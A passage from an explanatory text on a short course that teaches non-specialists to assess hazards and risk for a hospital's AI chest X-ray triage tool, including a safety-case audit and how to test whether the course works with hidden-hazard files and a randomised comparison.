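**Hazards.** After a 20-minute demonstration, the team follows an image from the X-ray machine to the radiologist and asks how each step could fail, as in an FMEA. It then asks the four STPA questions about one management decision, how many radiologists work the night shift. The team doesn't score the failures, because scoring takes time to learn and doesn't add any failures to the list.

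Finding some of the hazards requires no knowledge of AI. For example, the file mentions that staff reset the queue computer's clock by hand in spring and autumn. If they forget in spring, the clock runs an hour behind the scanners' clocks. An image then seems an hour newer than it is, so the four-hour waiting limit becomes five hours.

**Risk.** The hospital takes 4,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 40 show an emergency. The tool misses 10% of these, or four patients a month and 48 a year. If waiting seriously harms 5% of them, the hospital can expect 2.4 serious injuries a year, below its limit of three for this hazard. The teacher then reveals that doctors' estimates of the 5% figure range from 2% to 10%. The expected number of injuries is therefore between about one and five a year, and it exceeds the limit if the true rate of serious harm is above 6.25%.

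At this point the team should stop calculating and ask a doctor who can review what happened to past patients, because the decision depends on a number that nobody in the room knows. Participants who recognise that they need this help have learned more than those who defend the figure of 2.4.

The team reads a one-page safety case, which argues that the tool flags at least 85% of emergencies among the hospital's adult patients. The evidence is a test in which it flagged 900 of 1,000. A careful auditor can find in minutes that the test report, on a later page, gives the software version as 3.1, while the contract is for version 3.4. It is harder to notice that all the test images came from outpatient clinics, whose patients are usually less ill than those in an emergency department. For each gap, the team writes down what evidence would close it, such as a new test of version 3.4 on the hospital's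 own images.

The team decides whether to accept the risk, accept it with conditions or refuse it. It signs a page stating how much risk remains, which patients bear it, who can switch the tool off and what new fact would change the decision. Two teams can reach opposite decisions and both do well if the file supports their reasons.

The course doesn't cover one task in the table of roles, catching the tool's misses, because a radiologist can't learn it in five hours in a classroom. She needs a separate session where she reads real X-rays with known diagnoses, including some the tool got wrong, and gets feedback after each one.

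### Finding out whether the course works

None of the studies described here tested whether trained non-specialists find hazards in an AI system better than untrained ones, or whether training changed a purchase, an audit or a treatment once people were back at work. Asking participants whether they enjoyed the course or feel more confident wouldn't answer either question.

A better test is to hide known hazards in a file and count how many each person finds alone. The organisers would prepare two files of similar difficulty about systems that the course doesn't cover, each with ten hidden hazards. Half the participants would get the first file before the course and the second after it, and the rest would get them in the opposite order. If everyone got the files in the same order, scores could rise after the course just because the second file was easier.

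Measuring a course's effect requires an untrained group for comparison, because people improve with practice. Suppose participants find an average of 4 hazards before the course and 6.5 after it. If people who took both tests without the course went from 4 to 5, only 1.5 of the 2.5 extra hazards are due to the course, and the other one is due to practice. The organisers should decide at random who takes the course first, and can offer it to the others after the tests.

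The trial also needs enough participants. If individual gains typically differ from the average by about two hazards (the standard deviation), a trial with ten people in each group would detect a real benefit of 1.5 hazards only about a third of the time. With 29 in each group, it would detect that benefit about 80% of the time.

The markers shouldn't know who took the course, and they should count false hazards separately. For example, a participant might write that the tool could expose patients to too much radiation, which is impossible because it doesn't control the X-ray machine. If false hazards weren't counted, someone could score well by listing everything that came to mind, much like the KPMG employees whose criticisms didn't help. The markers should also give credit for any real hazard that the organisers overlooked.

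A hidden-hazard test can measure only whether people find the kinds of problem its writers thought of. A second test three months later would show whether the skill lasts and carries over to other systems, if it used an unfamiliar system and hazards written by someone who didn't teach the course. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would have to train staff at some hospitals and not others, then compare what the two groups buy, which controls they add and how many urgent cases wait too long.
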